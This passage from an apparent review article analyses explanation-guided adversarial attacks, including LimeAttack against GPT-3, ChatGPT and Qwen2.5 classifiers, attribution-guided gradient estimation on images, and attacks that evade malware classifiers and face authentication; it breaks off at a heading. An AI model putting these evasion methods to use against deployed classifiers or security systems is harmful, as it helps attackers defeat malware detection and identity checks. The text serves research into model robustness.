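Zhu and colleagues also attacked two language models current in 2023, using 100 film reviews and 100 queries per review. LimeAttack succeeded on 61% of the reviews with GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) and 25% with ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo). The researchers then gave ChatGPT 20 altered reviews from each attack, all produced against BERT. LimeAttack, LeapAttack and TextHacker each succeeded four times, and the other two attacks twice each. Samples of 20 are too small to rank the attacks, and OpenAI has since replaced both models.

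A more recent comparison is much less favourable to LimeAttack. Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *OASIS*, tested seven hard-label attacks with 1,000 queries, the same 10% limit on changed words and a minimum similarity to the original. Their target models included Qwen2.5, an open language model from Alibaba, both with a plain instruction to classify the text ("zero-shot") and after training on the task ("fine-tuned"). HQA-Attack, which starts from a text that already fools the model and then refines it, was the strongest rival on most of the other targets. The table gives success rates in per cent:

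| Target model | Attack | SST-2 | AG | Yahoo | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, zero-shot | LimeAttack | 47.2 | 53.6 | 49.4 | 38.3 |
| Qwen2.5, zero-shot | HQA-Attack | 18.5 | 19.3 | 18.7 | 16.1 |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | LimeAttack | 22.9 | 15.7 | 22.1 | 16.2 |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | HQA-Attack | 37.5 | 40.4 | 55.8 | 61.3 |
| DistilBERT | LimeAttack | 31.6 | 12.9 | 30.6 | 19.0 |
| DistilBERT | HQA-Attack | 43.8 | 32.5 | 55.6 | 73.9 |

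LimeAttack was the best single attack on zero-shot Qwen2.5 on all four datasets. VIWHard, which also identifies important words first but uses the attacker's own model to do so, came second each time. LimeAttack fell far behind on fine-tuned Qwen2.5 and on DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, especially on Yelp's long restaurant and shop reviews.

The number of queries the beam search uses may explain the gap on long texts. With the original settings, LimeAttack uses 133 queries to rank the words of an average Yelp review and 50 to replace the first word. Each further word can take 450, because the attack tries 50 synonyms in each of nine retained texts. The query budget runs out during the third word, when the attack has changed about 2.3% of the review. Chen and colleagues report that LimeAttack's successful attacks on Yelp change 2.2% to 3.5% of the text on average. HQA-Attack can start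 with many replacements and then undo those it does not need.

Chen and colleagues then searched for the best sequence of three attacks, each taking over when the previous one fails. The sequence they selected uses HQA-Attack, VIWHard and TextHacker, but not LimeAttack. The main results are for 1,000 queries, so they are compatible with LimeAttack's narrow lead at 100 but contradict the idea that it performs equally well at any budget.

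*LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) ranks positions without an explanation method. The attack starts with a random text that fools the target model and samples variations of it. It counts how often each changed position appears in the variations that fool the model, then favours changes at the positions with the highest counts. In an experiment on MR, using these counts raised the share of sampled texts that changed the label from 21.8% to 28.8%. The counts come from queries that the attack would send anyway, whereas LimeAttack uses part of its query budget on masked copies.

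Guo and colleagues do not compare their attack with LimeAttack, and the published success rates are not comparable. With 100 queries on MR and no 10% limit on changed words, their attack and the four other hard-label attacks they tested each fooled BERT on 93.6% of texts. Their attack changed 12.4% of the words on average, and the other four changed between 16.2% and 27.2%.

### Rankings from the attacker's own model

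An attacker can rank words without querying the target model by explaining a substitute model instead. Chiramal and Soh (2025), in *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI*, run LIME on their own BERT model, replace the highest-ranked words with synonyms from the WordNet dictionary, and test the altered texts on several substitute models. They send the target any text that fools at least half of the substitutes. The attacker needs only the target's type of task and class labels, not its gradients. Chiramal and Soh present this as an advantage over the PWWS attack, but Zhu and colleagues list PWWS among the attacks that need only scores.

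The evidence is a handful of sentences. Twelve versions of "possibility of bankruptcy. lack of assurance. Poor stability." each replaced one word with a synonym. About nine in ten fooled BERT, a third fooled Funnel, one fooled RoBERTa and none fooled DistilBERT. The version with "short stability" fooled two of three substitute models and then all three target models, one of them with a confidence of only 50.2%. In another example, replacing "poor credit history" with "short credit history" turned a 96.2% negative verdict on a loan applicant into a 98.2% positive one. But a short credit history is not the same as a poor one, so this is a doubtful case of evasion. The examples also cannot show how much LIME helped, because there is no comparison with replacing randomly chosen words.

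### Writing a new text around the important words

All the attacks described so far replace individual words within the original sentence. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (2026) identifies this as a limitation of existing hard-label attacks, including those that use LIME, and presents an attack that rewrites whole sentences. The attack targets systems that combine a retrieval step with a classifier, and the rewritten text has to mislead both.

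An attacker can also use an explanation to generate a new text. In *NaturalAdversaries*, Gabriel, Palangi and Choi (2022) use LIME to find the words that most influence a classifier, and train the language model GPT-2 to write texts from such words and a class label. To attack, they give GPT-2 the influential words from an existing text together with the opposite label. A second version uses gradients instead of LIME, so it needs access to the target model's internals.

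Gabriel and colleagues had crowd workers judge 150 texts from each method for naturalness and for their true label. On hate speech, the workers found 67% of the LIME-based texts natural, compared with 53% of TextFooler's, but only 30% fooled the target model, compared with 69% for TextFooler. On sentence pairs, 73% of the LIME-based texts were natural and 31% succeeded, compared with 57% on both measures for TextFooler. On a second classifier that the attacks had not targeted, the success rates for hate speech were much closer, at 55% for the LIME-based texts and 59% for TextFooler's. The gradient-based version produced the most natural texts but fooled the original target less often than the LIME version, at 21% on hate speech and 27% on sentence pairs.

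## Using attributions to narrow the search for image perturbations

A film review contains a few dozen words, but even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 values, each of which an attacker can raise or lower slightly. Many image attacks therefore estimate the target model's gradient, which shows how to change all the values at once. Estimating the gradient takes many queries, but an attribution may reduce the number needed by showing which values to leave out.

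### Estimating a gradient from random probes

With score access, the attacker adds a faint pattern of random noise to the image and queries the target model, then subtracts the same pattern from the original image and queries again. The difference between the two scores gives the slope in the direction of the pattern. The attacker repeats this with B patterns, multiplies each by its slope and takes the average:

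ĝ = (1/B) · Σ [ (f(x + δu) − f(x − δu)) / 2δ ] · u

Here f is the probability of the original class, δ is a small step size, and u is a probe pattern whose values are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. To lower the probability, the attacker moves the image slightly in the direction opposite ĝ and repeats the process.

With hard-label access, the attacker first has to move the image to the boundary between two classes, where a faint pattern can tip the decision either way. The attacker then uses +1 or −1 in place of the slope. Attacks with such limited information can work on commercial systems. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) fooled the Google Cloud Vision API.

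The estimate is correct on average but very noisy. If only one pixel value matters, that value causes the whole change in the score, yet the formula also assigns a random amount to each of the other 3,071. For small δ, the estimate from one probe is (u · g)u, where g is the true gradient. Its average is g and its average squared length is (d + 2)‖g‖² in d dimensions, so its total variance, or expected squared distance from g, is (d + 1)‖g‖². Averaging B probes divides this variance by B.

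An attacker with an attribution can restrict the noise to the k values with the highest scores. The variance of a one-probe estimate then falls to (k + 1)‖g_S‖², where g_S is the part of the gradient for those values. However, the estimate is biased because it is zero for all other values, no matter how many probes the attacker sends.

Suppose k is 300 and the chosen values hold 80% of the squared norm ‖g‖². The variance falls from 3,073‖g‖² to 301 × 0.8‖g‖² ≈ 241‖g‖², about a 13-fold reduction, but the estimate misses the other 20% of the squared norm. The table compares this choice with two worse ones. Its last two columns give the approximate cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient. For a short step of fixed length, the attacker lowers the score by this cosine times the largest possible fall.

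| Values probed | Share of squared norm | Variance of one probe, in ‖g‖² | Missed, in ‖g‖² | Cosine, 100 probes | Cosine, unlimited probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 | 100% | 3,073 | 0 | 0.18 | 1 |
| 300, good attribution | 80% | 241 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 300, chosen at random | 10% | 29 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| 300, bad attribution | 1% | 3 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The worst attribution produces the lowest variance because the values it selects barely affect the score. Low variance therefore does not show that an estimate is accurate. With 100 probes, the 300 values need to hold about 13% of the squared norm to match a search over the whole image. Adding probes does not make up for a poor choice of values, because the cosine cannot exceed the limit in the last column.

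With the good attribution, probing all values also eventually becomes better than probing only the chosen ones, but this takes about 10,800 probes, or 21,600 queries. This limit hardly matters here because the attacker could measure the slope for each value separately with fewer queries, using 6,144 for the whole image or 600 for the chosen values.

*QEBA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) proves a similar result for hard labels. If the attacker sends B probes in n dimensions, the expected cosine is roughly c · ρ · √(B/n), where ρ is the share of the gradient's length that lies in those dimensions and c is between 0.64 and 1. For a 224 by 224 pixel image and 100 probes, this gives about 0.02. In the paper's experiments, a sixteenth of the dimensions could hold half of the gradient's length, which by the formula doubles the cosine to about 0.04 (the paper reports 0.06, which exceeds its own upper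 bound). Dimensions chosen at random do not improve the cosine, because ρ falls as fast as √n does.

Their attack needs no explanation of the image. It restricts the noise to smooth patterns, to low frequencies, or to directions common among the gradients of other models. An attacker can therefore narrow the search without an attribution, so an attribution is useful only if it does better than these general restrictions.

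### When the service returns the explanation

Quan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022), in *On the amplification of security and privacy risks by post-hoc explanations*, tested how much an attacker gains if the service returns an explanation with every answer. They attacked ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photographs, using 100 images that it classified correctly. They counted only queries to the service, so receiving explanations did not add to the attacker's total.

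They chose six explanation methods. Five use the model's internals:

- Gradient returns the slope for each pixel value.
- SmoothGrad averages the gradients of several noisy copies.
- Integrated Gradients accumulates gradients along a path from a reference image.
- Guided Backprop alters the gradient calculation to keep only positive signals.
- Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer to produce a coarse map of important regions.

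The sixth is LIME. Quan and colleagues did not test SHAP.

There were two base attacks. With score access, the attacker estimates the gradient as above and tries to produce any wrong class while changing the image by an L2 distance of at most 1.25. With hard-label access, the attacker uses HopSkipJump, which starts from an image of the desired wrong class and moves along the boundary towards the original. This attack succeeds if it gets within an L2 distance of 12.5 of the original.

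The most successful variant mixes the explanation into every probe:

u′ = √λ · u + √(1 − λ) · e

where e is the explanation scaled to length 1 and λ sets the proportion of random noise. These are the success rates in per cent after 1,000, 4,000 and 8,000 queries:

| Explanation | Scores, 1,000 | Scores, 4,000 | Scores, 8,000 | Labels, 1,000 | Labels, 4,000 | Labels, 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
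| None | 6.7 | 10 | 20 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 18.6 |
| Gradient | 76.7 | 76.7 | 83.3 | 61.0 | 98.3 | 100 |
| SmoothGrad | 26.7 | 26.7 | 26.7 | 68.8 | 96.6 | 98.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 23.3 | 23.3 | 23.3 | 23.8 | 57.6 | 76.3 |

Quan and colleagues claim that these three explanations cut the number of queries tenfold at the same success rate. The table is consistent with that, since attacks using any of them succeed more often after 1,000 queries than the unaided attack does after 8,000. When the model returns scores, however, attacks using SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients stop improving after 1,000 queries, so the reduction applies only to success rates of about a quarter or less. Mixing in Guided Backprop or Grad-CAM, which differ more from the gradient, could make the attack worse.

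A second variant is closer to narrowing the search. It uses only the absolute value of each attribution score and adds stronger noise where that value is larger. For the three explanations close to the gradient, this again reportedly cuts queries, by a factor of three to five when the model returns scores and by a factor of two when it returns only labels. LIME, Guided Backprop and Grad-CAM gave only a limited improvement. Narrowing alone therefore gives much less than a tenfold reduction, and the rest comes from knowing whether to raise or lower each value. But this variant also has less bias. With SmoothGrad and access to the model's scores, it reaches 48.6% after 8,000 queries, compared with 26.7% for the mixing attack.

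In the third variant, the attacker trains a substitute model to match both the target model's answers and its explanations, then uses the substitute's explanations to shape the probes. When the target returned scores, this cut the number of queries about tenfold for SmoothGrad and by a factor of two to three for Integrated Gradients, Guided Backprop and Grad-CAM. It does not work with LIME, because the attacker cannot differentiate LIME's output with respect to the substitute's parameters.

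Quan and colleagues also compared their variants with existing attacks. One was Cheng, Dong and colleagues' method, which combines random probes with a prior guess at the gradient. Even with the target's true gradient as the guess, it succeeded on 50.0% of images after 1,000 queries, while the mixing attack succeeded on 76.7%. On hard labels, the attack of Li and colleagues used gradients from five other models and reached 39.0% after 8,000 queries, compared with 32.2% for the variant using absolute values of SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. Some explanations from the target were therefore less useful than gradients from other models.

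### Does lower variance explain the tenfold saving?

Quan and colleagues describe the advantage as a reduction in the variance of the estimated gradient. If the noise has variance 1 in each value, they derive a total variance for the mixing attack of

[ λ²(d + 1)‖g‖² + 4λ(1 − λ)(g · e)² ] / B

The variance falls to zero as λ approaches zero, because every probe becomes identical to e. This happens even if e is useless. The quality of the explanation mainly affects the squared bias, (1 − λ)²‖g‖²(1 − cos²θ), where θ is the angle between e and the gradient g.

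With λ = 0.9, as in the experiments, the formulas give a variance reduction of about 19% and a squared bias of at most 1% of ‖g‖². That variance reduction would save about 19% of the queries, much less than the 90% saved in the experiments. A squared bias that small would not keep SmoothGrad at 26.7% either.

The mismatch probably comes from the assumed strength of the noise. For an image with 150,528 values, noise with variance 1 has a length of about 388, so an explanation of length 1 hardly changes the probe. If the noise also had a length of about 1, the explanation would dominate the estimate. With the exact gradient as e, 100 probes would then give a cosine of about 0.96, compared with 0.03 for noise alone. The explanation would act more as a gradient oracle than as a guide to where to search, and the attacker would in effect follow it and use the queries to confirm its direction. That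 would explain both the large reduction in queries and the early halt when the explanation differs from the gradient.

### Explanations computed by the attacker

In *Black Box Explanation Guided Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Jing, Meng and colleagues (2019) build on the boundary attack, a hard-label method that starts with a misclassified image and makes random changes that bring it closer to the original. They use a black-box explanation of the target model to direct these changes, and report a 64% improvement in efficiency over the unguided attack.

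How many queries an attacker would save depends on whether that figure includes the queries for the explanation. If it means 64% fewer queries without counting the explanation, then at LIME's default of 1,000 queries per image, the attacker would save queries overall if the unguided attack needed more than about 1,560. A boundary attack on large images easily exceeds that number. However, the baseline is old. According to Li and colleagues, HopSkipJump beats the boundary attack by a substantial margin without using an explanation.

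*Out-of-the-box* (Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler, 2025) presents a more recent attack that uses explanations mainly to make the change smaller. It targets object detectors, which draw a box around each object and name it. The tool hides parts of the image, ranks pixels by their effect on the output, and looks for a minimal set of pixels sufficient for the detection. The attacker then changes only those pixels. Combining the tool with Square Attack, an existing black-box method, reduced the share of altered values from 98.7% to 7.2% at a similar success rate. This combination requires access to the model's confidence, and hiding parts of the image requires extra queries.

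In 62% of cases, the minimal set included pixels outside the detector's box, so an attacker cannot assume that the model relies only on the object. In a preliminary test with a single change and no refinement, altering the set's pixels inside the box removed 7.8% of YOLO's detections, and altering those outside removed 3.3%. The successful changes outside the box were smaller, averaging about 950 pixels, compared with 3,000 inside.

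### Regions from a substitute model

The attacker can compute the explanation on another model instead of obtaining it from the target. Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Local Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, run Grad-CAM on VGG16, a publicly available classifier, and keep the pixels with above-average scores. They assume the target model relies on much the same region. The target returns only its top class and that class's probability.

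They also use VGG16 to give the attack a head start. Before the main search, the attacker takes up to five gradient steps on VGG16, changing only the chosen region, and tests the result on the target each time. The experiments separate the two effects. These are the average numbers of queries for 410 images:

| Target model | Search method | Whole image | Region only | Region and head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
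| ResNet50 | Gradient estimation | 35,770 | 19,124 | 8,377 |
| ResNet50 | Random search | 452 | 405 | 223 |
| Inception-V3 | Gradient estimation | 65,189 | 18,186 | 12,627 |
| Inception-V3 | Random search | 895 | 716 | 280 |

Using the region alone saves 47% and 72% of the queries for gradient estimation, but only 10% and 20% for random search. The gradient method measures slopes for groups of 20 values, so one estimate for a whole ResNet50 image takes about 15,000 queries, and leaving out half the image halves that number. Random search changes a few pixels in each of 50 copies and combines the changes that lower the score most, so it doesn't need queries to cover the whole image. It uses fewer queries than gradient estimation but leaves visible white specks.

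All the gradient attacks succeeded on at least 98% of images. The random searches all reached 97.8% on ResNet50. On Inception-V3, the region raised their success rate from 83.7% to 86.8%, and the head start raised it to 92.7%.

Xiang and colleagues then restricted the random search to the area outside the Grad-CAM region. On animal pictures, with Inception-V3 as the target, this search succeeded on 61.3% of images, compared with 85.7% for a search inside the region. On images where both succeeded, searching outside the region took 783 queries and searching inside it took 412. Using random regions reduced performance less. Those searches succeeded on 80% to 82% of images and needed about 40% to 50% more queries than the Grad-CAM search on images that both solved.

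An earlier attack instead searches only the foreground, which it finds with a model trained to outline objects. Although this guide is cruder than the attribution, the attack needed 376 queries on ResNet50 and 678 on Inception-V3, slightly fewer than the search in the Grad-CAM region. Much of the benefit in these experiments may therefore come from knowing where the object is. Grad-CAM has the practical advantage of working on an ordinary classifier, whereas the outlining model needs training images with a label for every pixel.

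The substitute does not have to be very accurate. In a task with only cats and dogs, the target had an accuracy of 92.2%, and an unaided random search took 445 queries with 99% success. A substitute trained on 100 images per class had an accuracy of only 77.2% but cut the search to 204 queries with 98% success. With 50 images per class, the accuracy fell to 57.4%, and the attack took 426 queries with only 79% success. These attacks all used the head start as well as the region, so the results do not show how well the attribution alone works with a poor substitute. The target and the substitutes also used closely related networks, VGG19 and VGG16, which probably helped.

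### SHAP values with full access to the model

*Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Computer Vision using SHAP Values* (Mollard, Becker and Röhrbein, January 2026) describes an attack that uses SHAP scores in place of gradients. The attack selects very bright or very dark pixel values with large scores and changes each in proportion to the size of its score. According to the text, values with negative scores should be pushed towards the extremes, but the printed formula moves all selected values towards the middle of the range.

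The comparison is with an iterative version of the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel value by the same amount in the direction that increases the model's error. These are the misclassification rates:

| Images | Fast gradient sign method | SHAP attack |
|---|---|---|
| Animal faces | 52% | 73% |
| Human faces | 69% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 34% | 60% |
| Cats and dogs | 98% | 89% |

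The perturbation sizes are not comparable. Mollard and colleagues adjusted the strength of both attacks by eye until the changes were barely noticeable, and they give no common measure of distance. For animal faces, the gradient method's strength was 0.2 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, while the SHAP attack's was 50, a multiplier on the SHAP scores. On cats and dogs, where the gradient method succeeded more often, its strength was only 0.01. The SHAP attack may have succeeded more often on the other three datasets because it made larger changes to the pixels it selected.

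Mollard and colleagues describe the attack as white-box. It needs access to the model, enough images to compute the SHAP values, and a lot of computing power, so its success rates don't measure how many queries it would save under a query limit. Reproducing it through queries alone would take many queries, because each animal image has 12,288 values, and without further assumptions Kernel SHAP needs roughly that many queries to score each value individually.

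## Choosing which features to change in tabular and security data

An attacker can change any pixel in an image by the same small amount and still have an image. In a loan application, the fields have different units, some depend on others, and the applicant cannot change all of them. Data about computer programs have similar constraints. An attribution can show the attacker which feature counted most, but the attacker usually still has to find a new value that is both possible and effective.

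### From a ranking to a possible change

Suppose the lender's refusal depends mostly on the applicant's date of birth, then on existing debt, then on the purpose of the loan. The lender checks the date of birth against an identity document and may look up the debt in a credit register, but has to take the applicant's word for the purpose. The purpose may therefore be the first feature worth changing, even though it ranks third. The new value also has to be valid. For example, the number of dependants must be a whole number, and the loan purpose must be on the lender's list.

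Dependent features also complicate the choice. An applicant with a debt of 18,000 and an income of 36,000 has a debt-to-income ratio of 0.50. If she states a debt of 12,000, the ratio must fall to 0.33 to keep the record consistent. Suppose the refusal score rises by 0.02 for each 1,000 of debt and by 0.6 for each unit of the ratio. The lower debt then reduces the score by 0.12 directly and by another 0.10 through the ratio. An explanation that scores the two fields separately understates the effect of lowering the debt, because the two must change together. If two linked features push the score in opposite directions, separate scores overstate the effect.

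*Generating End-to-End Adversarial Examples for Malware Classifiers Using Explainability* (Rosenberg, Meir and colleagues, 2020) describes these difficulties for malware classifiers, which judge whether a program is malicious. Such classifiers combine several types of feature, and a careless change to one can stop the program from working. Rosenberg and colleagues criticise earlier attacks for using one algorithm both to select features and to change them all in the same way. They separate the two tasks. An explanation method ranks the features for a particular program, and a person then picks highly ranked features that are easy to change and that few other features depend on. A short list helps because each change takes manual work and may make the program look unusual to an anomaly detector.

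The attacker trains a classifier and ranks features by their importance to it. Rosenberg and colleagues claim that features important to one classifier are also important to others, even if the classifiers use different subsets of features and different training data. According to *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021), the classifier under attack consisted of boosted decision trees, and the explanation methods were Integrated Gradients, LRP, DeepLIFT and SHAP. The first three pass signals back through a neural network and cannot run on trees, so their rankings had to transfer from a neural network to trees.

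Even a feature ranking that carries over doesn't give the values to change those features to. LIME's bin edges provide candidate values, but only an exact decision rule gives the actual threshold.

### Binary features

A binary feature has only one other value, so choosing the feature also determines its new value. The sign of the attribution is easier to use than it is for a numeric feature such as debt, because the score measures the effect of the feature's presence relative to its absence. If a feature that is present has a positive score for the class "malicious", switching it to absent should make that class less likely.

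Amich and Eshete (2021), in *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks*, compared attacks with and without this kind of selection. They used three datasets:

- CuckooTrace, which they built from 40,000 Windows programs, has 1,549 binary features that record behaviour such as which libraries a program loads.
- EMBER describes a million Windows programs by 2,351 features taken from the files themselves, many of them numerical.
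- MNIST contains images of handwritten digits.

The attacker knows the features but not the model. In the unguided attack, the attacker changes the features of a malicious program step by step until the model classifies it as benign. On CuckooTrace, the attack may add features but not remove them. On MNIST, it adds random noise to the background of the image.

The guided attack first explains the original prediction, using LIME for the two malware datasets and SHAP for MNIST. It then changes only features with a positive score for the correct class. On CuckooTrace, the attack can only add features, so it chooses from those whose absence counted towards "malicious". The attack ignores the size of the score, so the experiment tests selection by sign rather than by rank.

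These are the models' accuracies in per cent:

| Dataset | Model | No attack | Unguided attack | Guided attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CuckooTrace | Multi-layer perceptron | 96 | 6.05 | 0 |
| CuckooTrace | Logistic regression | 95 | 21.75 | 0 |
| CuckooTrace | Random forest | 96 | 18.61 | 0 |
| CuckooTrace | Decision tree | 96 | 7.80 | 1.41 |
| CuckooTrace | Extra trees | 96 | 16.27 | 0 |
| EMBER | LightGBM (boosted trees) | 97.3 | 56.06 | 27.16 |
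| EMBER | Deep neural network | 93 | 12.08 | 11.70 |
| MNIST | Convolutional network | 99.4 | 33.10 | 24.67 |

Using the explanation lowered accuracy under attack by a further 13.4 percentage points on average. Accuracy fell to zero for four of the five models with binary features. Amich and Eshete attribute this to the feature selection, which removes unhelpful features and leaves only those for which a single flip is enough.

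In percentage points, however, binary features had only a small advantage. Feature selection lowered accuracy by a further 13.8 points on average on CuckooTrace and 12.6 on the other two datasets, with the largest fall, 28.9 points, for LightGBM on EMBER. The unguided attack had left little accuracy to remove on CuckooTrace, so the advantage is clearer as a share of the remaining accuracy. Selection removed between 82% and 100% of it on CuckooTrace, but 52%, 3% and 25% for the other three models.

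The idea for the selection came from a measure of wasted changes:

error = (changed features that still support the original class) / (all changed features)

Amich and Eshete computed this from an explanation of each altered input. In the unguided attack, the error averaged 36%, so more than a third of the changes seemed to work against the attacker. Selection reduced the error by about 20 percentage points. Part of this improvement is to be expected, because the same explanation method was used to choose the changes and to evaluate them. The fall in accuracy is better evidence, since it depends only on the target model's answers.

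The two measures do not always match. For the random forest, 51% of the guided changes still seemed to support "malicious", yet every attack succeeded. A few strong changes may have outweighed the rest, or LIME's explanations of the forest may have been wrong. Amich and Eshete suggest that LIME's linear fit is less accurate for such models. On EMBER, the unguided error was below 8% for both models, but selection added 28.9 points for one and 0.4 for the other.

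Amich and Eshete do not report how many queries or changed features each attack needed, so the experiment does not measure any saving in queries. They also changed only the lists of features and did not build altered programs. Changing a zero to a one in a list does not guarantee that a working program with those features exists, so the 0% accuracies are not success rates for real malware.

### Taking values from another input

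For features with many possible values, an attacker can borrow a value from an input that belongs to another class. Vu, Lai and Nguyen (2024), in *XSUB*, call the source of the value a "golden sample". The attacker collects several inputs from another class, gets an explanation for each, and keeps the input with the highest single attribution score. They then combine it with the original input x:

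x′ = x − α · x_K + β · g_K

Here x_K keeps the K most important values of x and sets all others to zero, and g_K does the same for the golden sample. The numbers α and β control the strength of the change. When both are 1, the attack is meant to replace the important values of x with those of the golden sample.

The number of queries is constant in that it does not grow with the number of features. The attacker needs a prediction and an explanation for x and for each candidate golden sample, but can choose the golden samples in advance and reuse them. The algorithm does no search afterwards and returns x′ without checking whether it fools the target model.

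The query count is this low only if the attacker already has labelled inputs from other classes and the service returns an explanation with each answer. Vu and colleagues used DeepExplainer, a version of SHAP that works through the layers of a neural network, so an outsider could not compute the same scores from the model's answers. An outsider could use Kernel SHAP instead, but would have to make its usual number of queries for x and for every candidate.

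Vu and colleagues tested the attack only on images, from CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, replacing one pixel at normal strength fooled the model on 10.30% of images. Amplifying the change by raising α to 100 increased this to 79.62%. With 90 pixels, α at 1 and β at 3, the success rate was 96.01%, but the altered patterns become visible once about 30 pixels are changed. Vu and colleagues compare their results with the 28.87% success rate of EG-Booster, a later explanation-guided attack by Amich and Eshete, which the one-pixel attack exceeds only when it amplifies the change.

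The amplification makes the 79.62% figure hard to interpret. With α at 100, a pixel value of 1 becomes −99 before the golden sample's contribution is added, while the model's normal inputs lie between about −2.4 and 2.8. The paper describes no step that brings the result back into this range, and an ordinary image file could not store it. The paper also reports no comparison with randomly chosen pixels, and a value this extreme might change the prediction from many positions.

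The method would need changes to work on tables. According to the paper's text, the top feature of the golden sample replaces the top feature of x, even if they are in different positions. A pixel value makes sense anywhere in an image, but in a table this swap could enter a debt of 9,000 as an account age. A tabular attacker would have to copy values within the same field, for example by replacing an applicant's debt with that of an approved applicant. Each copied value would then be realistic, but the combination might still contradict the fields the attacker left unchanged.

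### LIME on a substitute for an authentication system

Garcia, Choi and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Black-Box Attacks Against Model-based Authentication*, study systems that recognise a person by their face or a computer by the timing of its USB connections. Each system answers only "yes" or "no" to a claimed identity. The attacker knows some usernames but has no photographs or measurements of the other users. The attack succeeds if the system accepts the attacker as any one of these users.

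The attacker alters their own data, collects the system's outputs, and trains a substitute model on them. They run LIME on the substitute and draw new values for the top-ranked features from the intervals LIME gives. The substitute was trained on few outputs, and its accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%.

For faces, Garcia and colleagues used two kinds of feature. One was the pixels themselves. The other was a short list of numbers, called latent variables, from which a generative model reconstructs a natural-looking face. The table gives the share of attackers who gained access as someone else:

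| System | Features | Without LIME | With LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| USB timings, random forest | Timings | 71% | 57% |
| Faces, support vector machine | Pixels | 40% | 80% |
| Faces, random forest | Pixels | 100% | 100% |
| Faces, neural network | Pixels | 60% | 87% |
| Faces, support vector machine | Latent variables | 87% | 87% |
| Faces, random forest | Latent variables | 87% | 93% |
| Faces, neural network | Latent variables | 87% | 87% |
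| Face++, a commercial service | Latent variables | 53% | 60% |

The USB experiment used only seven computers, and LIME's apparent harm there was a drop from five successes to four. The face experiments had 15 attackers each, and on Face++ only one more attacker succeeded with LIME than without it. The clear improvements were from six successes to 12 and from nine to 13, both with pixels as features. Garcia and colleagues conclude that LIME helps more when there are more features. LIME made little difference to the number of queries, which averaged between 100 and 155 when attackers used it.

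The comparison does not isolate the effect of LIME, because the version without LIME also lacks the substitute model. A simpler attack using images of random noise also did well, gaining access for 87%, 73% and 93% of attackers on the three face models after an average of 22, 94 and 13 queries. But the systems usually identified these images as the same user, and Face++ rejected them all. Adding noise images to the training data stopped the noise attack. With this defence, the pixel attack on the support vector machine succeeded for 7% of attackers without LIME and 27% with it.

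Garcia and colleagues also tried changing only the top-ranked latent variable in an altered face that the system had accepted. According to LIME, the strongest evidence against acceptance would be a value of −8.16 or less for this variable. They moved it from 2 to −70, and the system rejected the face. LIME had therefore identified a variable that mattered, but its interval was a poor guide to the size of the change, which was about seven times what was needed to reach −8.16. The new face also looked different, especially in its skin tone and mouth. An attacker who wants a natural-looking face would have to spread the change over several variables, and a list of separate scores does not show which combination would work.

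### A hard-label attack on tables

Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary on the Table*, present an attack for tables that contain both numbers and categories. It uses SHAP to choose the features and the target model's labels to find their new values:

1. Choose a feature at random, with a higher probability for features that have larger absolute SHAP scores.
2. Give it a new value, using a random step for a number or another permitted category, and correct any value outside the valid range.
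3. Repeat with larger steps until the label changes.
4. Search between the last input with the original label and the first with a new one to find the boundary.
5. Move the changed features back towards their original values, as long as the label stays wrong.

An appendix also proposes moving the top-ranked feature in the direction of its SHAP sign, but this rule is unreliable. In the earlier linear example, each extra 1,000 of debt adds 0.03 to the refusal score. If the average debt is 20,000, debts of 18,000 and 25,000 have SHAP scores of −0.06 and 0.15. Both applicants need to lower their debt, but the rule would raise the second applicant's. The five steps above avoid this mistake by trying random changes and checking the label.

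Kazoom and colleagues tested eight models on five datasets, including credit approvals, Titanic passengers and tic-tac-toe boards. Success rates ranged from 95.37% to 100%, and the attack took three to ten iterations on average. They do not report the number of queries, and an iteration may need more than one. Their analysis of query use also leaves out the computation of the SHAP scores. For an attacker who sees only labels and has to compute SHAP through queries, this computation could require more queries than any other step.

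Kazoom and colleagues report no run without SHAP, so their success rates do not show whether the ranking helped. The ranking can do little to narrow the search on the Balance-Scale dataset, which has only four features. On the credit data, they compare their attack with an earlier black-box attack by Agarwal and Ratha. The new attack succeeded on 97.43% of inputs for logistic regression and 95.73% for a decision tree, compared with 59.54% and 32.37% for the earlier one. But the attacks differ in more than their use of SHAP, and Kazoom and colleagues do not report how much their attack changed the inputs.

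Some of the successes may not be evasion, because the attack checks that each value is valid but not that the correct class is still the same. In Balance-Scale, the correct answer is the side on which weight times distance is larger. With a weight of 2 at distance 3 on the left and a weight of 5 at distance 1 on the right, the left side wins by 6 to 5. If the attacker moves the right-hand weight to distance 2, the right side wins by 10 to 6, and a model that changes its answer is correct. The same can happen when an attacker changes a square on a tic-tac-toe board.

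## Choosing the next query when copying a model

An evasion attacker can stop at the first input that the target model misclassifies. An attacker who wants to copy the model needs labelled inputs from every region where the model gives a different answer, and a query helps only if its answer adds new information. A loan model would probably refuse all of a thousand applications that differ by a few dollars, and those answers would improve the copy very little.

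The AUTOLYCUS attack of Oksuz and colleagues chooses more informative inputs by using the explanation's ranking of the features and, when the explanations come from LIME, the bin edges. Magara and colleagues tested the ranking and the bin edges separately. The ranking made no difference on average. The bin edges often helped a lot, but the attacker could usually compute equally good ones without the service.

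### How AUTOLYCUS searches

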